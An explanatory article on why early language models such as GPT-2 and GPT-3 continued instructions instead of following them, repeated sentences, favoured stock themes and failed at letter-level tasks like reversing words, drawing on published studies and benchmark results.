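# Why early language models failed at simple instructions, repeated themselves and favoured certain topics

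## What were early language models, and what are the three failures?

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. To write, the program picks a next piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Between 2019 and early 2023 the best-known language models came from the company OpenAI, and they wrote very well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed about 80 people a mix of real news articles and articles written by the model GPT-3, each around 200 words long. The readers correctly judged which kind an article was 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

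The same generation of models often failed at tasks a child can do, such as copying a sentence or naming the fourth word of a line. They could get stuck repeating one sentence endlessly. They also drifted towards a few stock subjects that the user had not raised.

### Predicting the next token

The pieces are tokens, usually words or fragments of words. A model computes the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

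$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

The probability of "the dog barked" is the probability of "the" at the start, times the probability of "dog" after "the", times the probability of "barked" after "the dog". During training, the model computes these probabilities for real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in the larger models) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody marks which parts of the text are questions and which are answers.

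GPT-2 was trained on text from about 8 million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) chose pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and others had voted up. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered archive of the web, with books and Wikipedia added.

A procedure called byte-pair encoding fixes the list of tokens beforehand. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges neighbours that often occur together into new tokens, until the list reaches the length its designers chose. GPT-2's list had 50,257 entries. A common word usually becomes one token, so the model receives it as a single number, without its letters. A rare word usually becomes several tokens. Brown and colleagues estimate that a GPT-3 token covers about 0.7 of a word.

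### Base models, tuned models and prompts

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in ordinary text. OpenAI still sells one, *davinci-002*, to developers, and warns on the model's page that such models "are not trained with instruction following". An instruction-tuned model starts as a base model and is trained further on instructions with good responses, on human ratings of responses, or on both.

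Users steer either kind with a prompt, the text that the model continues. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples, as in "Translate into French: cheese =". A few-shot prompt puts several worked examples before the new case. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples affect its output only as part of the prompt's text.

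Examples could make a large difference. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly zero-shot, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, another such set, its score rose only from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% with many examples. The model had the same facts available in every condition. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of the training text, and that the examples helped the model adapt. A low zero-shot score can therefore mean either that a model lacks an ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out. Brown and colleagues could not say in general whether examples teach a new task or only point to one the model has already learned.

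### From probabilities to text

The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses those probabilities to choose a word. In an invented example, only four words can follow the prompt "She poured the tea into the": "cup" with probability 0.50, "pot" with 0.30, "sink" with 0.15 and "piano" with 0.05.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "cup" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and "piano" turns up once in twenty runs. Temperature changes the odds before the draw. If the model gives token *i* a raw score $u_i$, its probability at temperature *t* is

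$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

This raises each original probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *t* = 0.5, for instance, it squares the four probabilities and divides each square by 0.365, the sum of the squares.

| Next word | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| pot | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
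| sink | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A low temperature brings sampling close to greedy decoding. At a high one, the absurd word comes up about one time in eight.

Beam search looks further ahead by keeping the few most probable partial texts at each step (the number kept is the beam width) and comparing them as they grow. With a width of two, it keeps both "cup" and "pot". Suppose the likeliest word after "cup" has probability 0.4, and the likeliest word after "pot" has 0.9. The two-word continuations then have probabilities of 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, so beam search ranks the one with "pot" higher, although greedy decoding had already discarded it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed another method, nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up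 to a chosen share.

Researchers switched between these methods from task to task. Radford and colleagues decoded greedily when GPT-2 answered questions about a document, but for summaries they sampled from the two most probable tokens, partly to reduce repetition. Brown and colleagues used beam search with a width of four for GPT-3's free-form answers. Bad text from an early model could therefore result from the model's probabilities or from the method used to choose tokens based on them.

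### The models, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The early period runs from 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, to early 2023, when it offered developers a chat model called gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion (largest of four sizes) | base |
| GPT-3, or davinci | May 2020 | 175 billion (largest of eight sizes) | base |
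| InstructGPT | first version January 2021; default in OpenAI's service January 2022 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | GPT-3 tuned on human demonstrations, later also on human rankings |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | undisclosed | tuned on demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | undisclosed | tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | undisclosed | tuned on dialogues and human rankings |

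OpenAI at first published only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good sample, and that even on subjects common in the training data, only about half the outputs were reasonable.

What an experiment on the 2022 models can show depends on exactly which models it used. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT models that had the same architecture and differed only in the tuning, so differences in behaviour can be attributed to the tuning. The InstructGPT models available to customers were not quite the same as those in the paper. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says in a footnote that they came from a "similar but slightly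 different training method".

The model text-davinci-002, which many researchers tested, is further removed from davinci. OpenAI listed it among the latest versions of GPT-3 in a post that Analytics India Magazine covered in March 2022. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), it was developed from code-davinci-002, a model for writing computer code that was also the base of the GPT-3.5 series. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 therefore means changing both the base model and the tuning. Text-davinci-002 also did not go through reinforcement learning, in which a model is adjusted to earn higher scores. That came with text-davinci-003, according to a post by the data company Scale quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022).

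ChatGPT appeared in the same week as text-davinci-003. OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT. Its trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model.

### Three ways to fail

Each of the examples that follow is invented, except where a source is named.

**The model continues an instruction instead of following it.** For example, if the prompt is "List three red fruits," the model might write "List three yellow fruits. List three green vegetables." The reply is grammatical and on topic, but it doesn't name any fruits. In a real sample from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 answered with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big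 bang and evolution, without explaining any of them.

**Early language models could get stuck repeating a sentence.** For example, given the prompt "The town opened a new library in March", a model might write "The library is open to the public" over and over until it reaches the length limit. OpenAI listed "repetitive text" among GPT-2's faults when it announced the model. GPT-3 was better, but Brown and colleagues still found samples that repeated the same ideas within a document.

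One failure is that the model turns a neutral prompt into a story on a stock theme. Given "The Scottish man came into the office and", it writes about whisky in eight runs out of ten, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. A tuned model can show the same fault by using the same heroine in seven out of ten stories when it is free to write about anything.

### Does a predictor have any reason to obey?

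All these failures raise the question of whether learning to predict text gives a model any reason to perform the tasks that appear in it. Radford and colleagues argued that it does, because the web is full of tasks together with their solutions. Their training set, for example, contained sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it. A model that can translate will predict the end of such a sentence better than a model that cannot, so a large enough model should learn tasks "in order to better predict them". To test this on summaries, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after news articles. Removing this cue lowered GPT-2's average score by 6.4 points, but even with it, the model's summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

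Ouyang and colleagues take the opposing view that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, and that a model can predict text well without following instructions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the leaders of that work, explained that the model produced the moon-landing output by guessing how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage.

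Suppose, using invented numbers, that "List three red fruits." appears in the training text on an exercise sheet 40% of the time, where the next word is "List" again. The other 60% of the time an answer follows, starting with "Apples", "Cherries", "Strawberries" or "Raspberries" at 15% each. A perfect predictor reproduces these probabilities, so sampling from it gives an answer in most runs. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, never gives an answer because "List" is more likely than any single fruit, even though the four fruits together are more likely than "List".

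This also suggests why worked examples help. A page that opens with two answered requests is unlikely to be an exercise sheet. Results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, are consistent with this explanation. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. When Radford and colleagues filtered out common words that rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 63.2%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 72.5% with one, but 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples that made the format clear. In Brown and colleagues' news experiment, GPT-3 was given only the first sentence of an article and often continued it as if it were a tweet, adding replies. They had to put three whole articles into the prompt to get a fourth.

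The argument applies less well to repetition. People rarely write the same sentence forty times, so text sampled from a perfect predictor would rarely contain such a run. But once a text contains forty copies, a forty-first is a reasonable prediction. An explanation of repetition must therefore cover how the model gets from the first copy to the fortieth, and whether its probabilities or the decoding method causes this.

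A model that uses stock themes may be reproducing the patterns in its training text or exaggerating them. If one in twenty web stories about Scotsmen mentions whisky, a model that mentions it in one in twenty of its own such stories matches its source, while one that mentions it in eight in ten exaggerates. Telling the two apart requires counting how often the theme appears in both the training text and the model's outputs. For a tuned model, these counts are not enough, because the people who rated its answers also influenced what it writes.

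## How well did early models follow simple instructions?

The Turking Test measures how well a language model follows written instructions. It is named after Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people called turkers do short tasks for small payments. Researchers often hire turkers to write questions and sentences for datasets. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave instructions based on these tasks to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It did so badly that they tried easier tasks, and it failed those too.

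### The Turking Test

The hardest tasks were to write material for three well-known datasets. For SNLI, GPT-2 received the caption of a photo and had to write three more captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. It had to write questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph answers for SQuAD, and questions about the highlights of a news story for NewsQA. Only the SQuAD instructions lacked worked examples.

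The next tasks required only some knowledge of grammar. GPT-2 had to list all the nouns in a sentence, or only those that met a condition, such as plural nouns starting with a vowel.

In the easiest tasks, the model had to write the *n*th word or *n*th letter of a sentence. This required no grammar, and Efrat and Levy note that one line of Python code could do it.

Efrat and Levy made the scoring generous. They refined each instruction on a few cases and kept the wording that worked best. GPT-2 could open with an introduction such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:" without losing credit. Scorers ignored irrelevant text after a correct answer, because GPT-2 rarely produced the token that ends a text. Efrat and Levy tried both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling (with *p* = 0.9) and reported the better result for each task. For the dataset tasks, they picked source texts that human workers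 had found easy. GPT-2 had to write only three questions and no answers, which was less than the people who wrote SQuAD had to do.

| Task | Outputs scored | Correct | Score for always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write three captions (SNLI) | 500 | 0.4% | – |
| Ask questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 500 | 0.2% | – |
| Ask questions about news highlights (NewsQA) | 500 | 4.2% | – |
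| List all the nouns | 100 | 9.0% | – |
| List the nouns that meet a condition | 689 | 3.5% | – |
| Write the *n*th word | 832 | 2.0% | 6.4% ("the") |
| Write the *n*th letter | 832 | 1.3% | 13.8% ("e") |

The SQuAD score comes from a single correct output. On the word task, a program that always answers "the" would have scored three times as high as GPT-2.

That comparison also suggests that miscounting wasn't the main problem. Picking a random word from a sixteen-word sentence gives the right answer about 6% of the time, so a model that always answered with a word from the sentence, but couldn't count, should have scored well above 2%. The letter task is harder to interpret because GPT-2 receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

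GPT-2 didn't always score higher on easier tasks. It did better on NewsQA than on naming a word, probably because any sensible question on the topic counted as correct. The worked example in the NewsQA instructions, which Efrat and Levy considered as a possible reason, seems unlikely to explain the result, because the SNLI instructions had one too and GPT-2 scored almost nothing there. When asked to list nouns, it succeeded only a few times, mostly on short sentences.

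A low score could mean that GPT-2 never attempted the task, or that it attempted it and got it wrong. To separate the two, Efrat and Levy checked whether each output had the right form, meaning that it would have been a correct answer for some other source text. In samples of 50 outputs per task, 12% had the right form on SNLI, 6% on SQuAD and 22% on NewsQA, so most outputs weren't attempts. Most attempts also failed. On SNLI, outputs with the right form were thirty times as common as correct ones, so a prompt that only got GPT-2 to attempt the task more often would still have left most of its answers wrong.

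### What GPT-2 wrote instead

Efrat and Levy also read 150 outputs from each dataset task and sorted the mistakes. Most of the mistakes make sense as guesses about how a document that begins with the prompt would continue. This is an interpretation, since they did not examine the model's internals, but it fits the details well.

GPT-2 continued the source text in 24% of NewsQA outputs, 17% of SNLI outputs and only 3% of SQuAD outputs. After three highlights about an app for dissecting a virtual cadaver, it wrote what looks like a fourth, about scientists who say that such apps offer a new way to study anatomy. Lists of highlights vary in length, so another item is a reasonable prediction. Efrat and Levy found that the mistake was more common when the source was short, and SQuAD's source texts are full paragraphs. A short list may look less finished than a paragraph.

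In 19% of SNLI outputs, GPT-2 continued the instructions instead of following them. One output began "See if your caption reveals what the dog is doing" and went on to a new example. The SNLI instructions list three rules, each with an example about dogs in a field, so a fourth rule is a plausible continuation of the text.

Some outputs (11% on SNLI and 6% on NewsQA) drew on the worked example instead of the new case. Given a caption about a woman with a pink cellphone, GPT-2 repeated the caption and added two sentences about puppies and animals outdoors, both taken from the instructions. Given highlights about an auction that included a rhinestone-studded glove, it generated a question about the politician Sarah Palin, who appears only in the worked example. In ordinary documents, people and things mentioned early on tend to come up again, so repeating them often improves a model's predictions.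 A model needs more than this pattern to learn that a worked example shows only the form of an answer.

The NewsQA instructions ban "why" questions and most "how" questions, but 49% of outputs contained at least one. Given highlights about a football match, GPT-2 generated three consecutive questions beginning with "why". Bans are hard for a model that predicts text because a ban has to mention what it forbids, and in most text a word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again. To follow the ban, the model has to learn that "do not write" makes the word less likely.

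On SQuAD, the most common fault, found in 38% of outputs, was that every question was either unrelated to the paragraph or so general that it would suit any paragraph. One output asked whether the passage was "interesting/rich/interesting". A generic reading worksheet has roughly this kind of question, and the instructions resemble the top of one.

On the simpler tasks, GPT-2 often repeated its input. Copies of the sentence or the whole instruction made up 10% of outputs when it had to list all the nouns, 30% when there was a condition, 46% when it had to write the *n*th word and 59% for the *n*th letter. Copying is a reasonable fallback for a model that predicts web text, because few web pages contain a request for the fourth word of a sentence followed by the answer, while many repeat a quoted sentence or a heading. Once the model has produced one copy, a second becomes more likely. Wording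 also mattered a lot. The instructions for the word and letter tasks were almost identical, but among the repetitive outputs that Efrat and Levy sampled, 96% of those from the letter task began by copying the sentence and none of those from the word task did.

Greedy decoding is known to encourage repetition, but replacing it with nucleus sampling, which reduces repetition, did not improve GPT-2's scores. Nucleus sampling scored 0% on both noun tasks and did worse than greedy decoding on the word and letter tasks. If GPT-2 had assigned the right answers a good share of the probability, sampling should have produced some of them.

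### GPT-3 and the moon landing

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but it could still continue an instruction instead of following it. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing "to a 6 year old in a few sentences" and replied with four new requests, on topics such as gravity and evolution. All four kept the phrase "to a 6 year old", and one also kept "in a few sentences".

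GPT-3 used a good deal of the prompt, including the audience and the kind of topic, to write more prompts instead of answering it. InstructGPT, the tuned version, answered in one sentence that people went to the moon and sent back pictures.

OpenAI suggests that the tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. On this view, GPT-3 could already explain the moon landing but didn't treat the prompt as a request for an explanation. That is plausible for the moon landing, which many web pages explain, but less convincing for GPT-2 and the *n*th word, where sampling produced hardly any right answers.

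One example can't show how often GPT-3 did this, and OpenAI chose it to advertise the improved model.

### Five sentences that end in "house"

Tuned models stopped answering requests with more requests, but they still broke simple rules about form. In early 2023, Asher, Bhar and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 for five sentences each that end with the word "house" (*Limits for learning with Language Models*, 2023). Two of ChatGPT's sentences did, including "The storm destroyed the old house", and only one of GPT-3.5's did. All ten sentences contained the required word, but seven had it in the wrong place, and four of those seven opened with "The house was".

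Asher and colleagues call these results anecdotal, because they had limited access to the models and the replies changed from day to day. They add that they ran many trials of each type of example to make sure the results recurred.

The last word is hard to control because the model writes from left to right and can't go back. To end on "house", it has to choose an opening that leaves room for the word at the end. In terms of probabilities, it should weigh each opening like this:

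$$P(\text{opening} \mid \text{ends in "house"}) \propto P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{ends in "house"} \mid \text{opening})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally starts a sentence with "The house" 60% of the time and "They moved into" the other 40%. Only 2% of sentences that start with "The house" end in "house", compared with 30% of those that start with "They moved into". Multiplying each opening's probability by its chance of ending in "house" gives 0.012 and 0.12, so a model that respected the constraint would choose "They moved into" ten times as often.

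The last factor in the formula is difficult to calculate because it depends on words that the model hasn't written yet. An exact calculation would have to consider every way of finishing the sentence, so in practice the model's parameters have to supply an estimate while it is choosing the first word. The word "house" in the instruction also makes "house" more likely straight away, which favours the worse opening. A rule about the first word avoids these problems because the model only has to get the word it is currently writing right.

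*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,080 writing constraints of 13 kinds. The constraints come from real text, such as Wikipedia articles and old books, so each has at least one natural solution. In July 2023, GPT-4 succeeded every time when it had to begin a sentence with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when it had to end with one. The other models tested, including the one behind ChatGPT, had no real success with constraints on endings. Most of them could easily include given words somewhere in a sentence.

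Rules about the middle of a sentence were harder still. All five models did poorly on tasks such as writing a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". This is the writing counterpart of the Turking Test's *n*th-word task. It requires counting as well as planning, so failures are harder to attribute to left-to-right writing alone. A rule about the last word needs no counting, so the gap between 100% and 40–60% is better evidence for that explanation.

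GPT-4 met 50.9% of all the constraints at the first attempt. When Yao and colleagues told it which parts of a constraint it had missed and let it try again, its score rose but levelled off at 66%.

### Were the prompts to blame?

Efrat and Levy had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and were still waiting when they wrote their paper. They therefore tested a model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and their 2% result can't be generalized to all early language models. They acknowledged that a larger model might do better.

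Users who did have access to GPT-3 disagreed about what its failures meant. The forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* opened with the worry that people were making the model look better than it was by retrying until they got a good reply, trimming off the bad parts and sharing only the interesting results. One commenter argued that bad prompts and bad decoding settings were a bigger source of error. The commenter roughly estimated that picking the best samples can make a one-in-a-hundred success look routine, while a bad setup can turn a routine success into a one-in-a-billion event. For instance, at a temperature of 0, a model whose most probable answer is wrong will give that answer every time. If the user instead drew several samples and ranked them, the right answer might almost always rank first. The commenter said that some widely shared GPT-3 failures had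 arisen in this way.

Another participant objected that a model combined with a ranking step is a different system from the model alone. I think this is the real disagreement between the two sides.

One good prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a model that follows instructions should do the task when asked in plain words that any reader would understand.

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, measured how much the wording of instructions affects a model's answers. They took 12 tasks with instructions written for people and rewrote them to suit the model. They broke long paragraphs into lists, reworded "don't" instructions as "do" instructions, split complicated tasks into steps and replaced abstract descriptions with concrete ones. They scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. With no examples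 in the prompt, the rewriting raised the average score of GPT3-instruct, a tuned version of GPT-3, from 33% to 50%. With five examples, the score rose from 44% to 58%. The GPT-2 models gained less, 6.7 points on average.

Many of the mistakes that rewriting fixed resemble those in the Turking Test. GPT3-instruct copied lines of the instructions, went on to a follow-up task or ignored instructions not to do something. It also sometimes reverted to a more familiar task. For example, when told to give an incorrect answer to a question about the capital of the US, it wrote "Washington, DC".

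These results support the view that bad prompts explain only part of the failure. In a sample of 100 cases, rewriting the instructions fixed 24 failures, left 31 in place and caused 4 new ones. Some rewrites also did part of the task for the model. One original instruction asked for questions that need common sense to answer, and the new version told the model to use phrases such as "what may happen" and "why might". A person had already worked out what a common-sense question looks like, so the model only had to fill in the pattern. Efrat and Levy had also refined their wordings, and an instruction to write the fourth word of a sentence is already so short and concrete that it is hard to see how a rewrite could have simplified it.

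Collections of failures can't show how often GPT-3 went wrong. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list 157 tests from August 2020, with 71 successes (45%), 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the tests to be difficult. They had also tried the tests beforehand on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled well, without keeping a count.

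Most of the tests are unfinished stories, so they test common sense more than instruction-following. Some of the failures also have a second explanation. In one story, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis take this to mean that GPT-3 treated grape juice as a poison. But the bad cold and the careless pouring fit a story about poisoning, and a model that predicts how stories continue might reasonably supply the usual ending.

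### People and odd prompts

Judging a model fairly also requires knowing how people respond to the same prompt. Earlier work found that models perform about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones, and took this as a sign that they don't use instructions the way people do. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this conclusion in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving such prompts to people on Mechanical Turk.

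Each prompt contained two sentences, and the participant answered yes or no. The intended task was inference, which means deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first. Some participants saw a proper instruction for this task between the sentences. Others saw an irrelevant remark, no instruction, or a clear instruction for a different task, such as judging whether the two sentences mean the same thing. When the instruction was for a different task, Webson and colleagues chose sentences for which the two tasks have opposite answers, so they could tell from each reply which task the person had done.

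People mostly did the inference task even when the prompt was an irrelevant remark. When the remark was a complaint about Middle English grammar, they gave the right answer 79% of the time, and four tuned models scored between 67% and 83%. A model that does the task despite a nonsensical prompt is therefore behaving much as people do.

When a clear instruction asked for a task other than inference, people did that task, but T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 often still did inference. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot from one instruction to another. When the instruction was to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, people followed it, but GPT-4 answered the inference question every time.

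The Turking Test's instructions are clear, so how people handle nonsense doesn't excuse GPT-2's scores. Efrat and Levy didn't test people on their exact prompts, but crowd workers had completed the original dataset tasks with high agreement. Those workers had the advantage of a web page with labelled boxes that showed where to type each question. GPT-2 had only text, so Efrat and Levy replaced the boxes with written cues such as "Write questions about them:". Without these cues, GPT-2 scored 0% on all three dataset tasks.

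### Results from 2025 and 2026

Models have since come close to a perfect score on COLLIE. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives 99.0% for GPT-5 and 98.4% for o3, an earlier model. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. GPT-4.1, which answers directly, scored 65.8%. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 96.9%, so size doesn't explain the gap.

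The left-to-right explanation predicts this, because a model that can draft a sentence in its working, detect a wrong final word and try again no longer has to get the opening right first time. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differ in their training.

Harder tests still separate the best models. IFBench, from the research institute Ai2, combines several rules in one request. A response might need sentences of equal length, a keyword in an exact position, or no two neighbouring words that start with the same letter. Ai2 (2026) reported a top score of 82.9% in May, for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and three leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of those three, Claude Opus 4.7, nevertheless ranked near the top of a broader index of ability. Declan Jackson, whose company Artificial Analysis runs the test, thinks this is because AI companies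 focus their training more on coding and tool use, and progress there rarely carries over to following exact instructions.

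## Why could early models not reverse a word?

In 2020, GPT-3 could sometimes restore a common word whose middle letters had been scrambled, but it almost never restored one written backwards. Brown and colleagues tested this with five kinds of puzzle, in which GPT-3 had to restore a distorted word. They used the 10,000 most frequent English words with 5 to 14 letters and included 100 solved examples in each few-shot prompt.

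| Distortion | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbol between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled, except the first two and last two | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Letters shuffled, except the first and last | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
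| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

Giving GPT-3 100 examples raised its score at least fourfold on the first four puzzles. But on reversal, it got about 48 words right out of 10,000 with one example and 44 with 100.

This is surprising because reversing a word should be easier than unscrambling one. Shuffled letters can be arranged in many ways, so the solver has to search for an arrangement that makes a word, whereas a reversed word has only one solution, which a fixed rule produces. Every answer was also a common English word, so the failure isn't explained by models' tendency to do badly when the right answer is an improbable string, as in ciphers.

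### Words as tokens

The usual explanation is tokenization. GPT-3 received text as tokens, and Brown and colleagues pointed out that the word puzzles required it to pull them apart. Byte-pair encoding merges only frequent letter sequences, and backwards words are rare, so a word and its reversal are usually split in different places.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). The reversed word, "yrrebwarts", might hypothetically split into "yr", "re", "bw" and "arts". To turn it back into "strawberry", the model would receive four numbers, say 812, 265, 9303 and 5889, and have to produce the three numbers that stand for "str", "aw" and "berry". The seven numbers have no visible relation to one another.

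To get from one list to the other, the model needs the spelling of every token it reads, and it has to go through the letters from the end and find tokens that spell the result. It can't simply learn the reverse of each token, because the tokens don't match one to one. "Arts" backwards is "stra", which is one letter too long for "str", so the model has to save the "a", join it to the "w" of "bw" to make "aw", and assemble "berry" from the remaining letters. It also has to do most of this before writing anything, because the first token of the answer depends on the last token of the input.

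Models can learn spellings indirectly because training text contains the same word split into tokens in different ways. But one word can involve many tokens, each with a spelling to learn. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways "strawberry" can appear, with capitals, a leading space or punctuation, and these involve 22 different tokens. "Apple" has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary.

This account explains why a hundred examples didn't help. To a model that lacks the spellings, each example, such as "stcejbo = objects", is a pair of unrelated number sequences. The account also fits the high score on inserted symbols, because a symbol after every letter stops the tokenizer from merging letters. But that puzzle is also easier because the letters stay in order, so a better test would use reversed words with their letters separated.

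### Hyphens between the letters

*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, December 2022) tested whether text-davinci-003, a tuned successor of GPT-3, could reverse strings. Given a short instruction and 50 solved examples, the model reversed 46.4% of the strings exactly. With hyphens between the letters, so that "r-e-w-o-l-s" had to become "s-l-o-w-e-r", the score rose to 75.8%, although the longer prompts had room for only 25 solved examples.

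The gain of 29 points is good evidence that tokens make reversing words harder. But a model that reads tokens can still reverse some words, as the score of 46.4% shows. GPT-3 had scored only 0.44% two years earlier. Both models read tokens, so something other than removing tokens caused that improvement. It is hard to say what, because the models and the prompts both differed.

Hyphens made other tasks harder. The share of fully scrambled words that text-davinci-003 restored fell from 50.8% to 16.2%, and its score on correcting misspelled words fell from 78.8% to 64.0%. Both tasks require recognising a word, and most of what a model has learned about "homes" is tied to the tokens in which "homes" normally appears, none of which are in "h-o-m-e-s". Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that separating the letters makes the model's original training less useful. The smaller number of examples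 may also have lowered the scores.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a much smaller model, T5-small, which they trained to reverse strings. With ordinary tokens, it reversed 49.3% of strings made of tokens seen in this training and 0.25% of strings made of other tokens. When they split both the input and the output into single letters, the same model scored 99.8% and 97.3%. The token version had learned to reverse only particular tokens it was trained on, while the letter version had learned a rule that also worked on other strings. Since only the splitting changed, this is the strongest support for the tokenization account.

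### GPT-4 and scrambled sentences

GPT-4 could read scrambled text, which suggests that tokens did not hide letters from it completely. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) took 418 sentences from news coverage between March and August 2023, too recent for the models to have memorised, and shuffled all the letters in every word. One sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna", which GPT-4 restored as "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament".

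Edit distance is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4 removed more than 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals. With a few worked examples, GPT-3.5-turbo removed 73%.

GPT-4 must therefore have learned a great deal about which letters its tokens contain, including odd fragments such as those in "ermtnoTuna". Reversing a single word is still harder, because the order of the letters matters and there is no surrounding sentence to help. Unscrambling depends hardly at all on letter order, and someone who has worked out "2023 Masters" can guess "Tournament" from the context.

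Cao and colleagues couldn't say why GPT-4 did so well, but they tested the idea that models learn to restore scrambled text from training text full of errors. They trained the open model Llama-2-13b further, only to predict the next token, on Wikipedia articles in which some words had scrambled letters. Afterwards it was much better at restoring scrambled sentences, and on fully scrambled ones it overtook Falcon-180b, a model with more than ten times as many parameters. How much a model knows about letters thus depends partly on its training text.

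### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

The best-known letter problem is counting the "r"s in "strawberry". For a long time, even the largest models answered two. Most explanations attributed this to tokenization. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) checked whether the errors fit that explanation.

Researchers drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text and asked seven models about them. The models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell the string out first.

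| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence of a letter | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence of a letter | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The "strawberry" question belongs to the easiest of the four types. Models were worse at identifying a letter's position than at counting how often it occurs, and reversing a word depends entirely on the positions of its letters.

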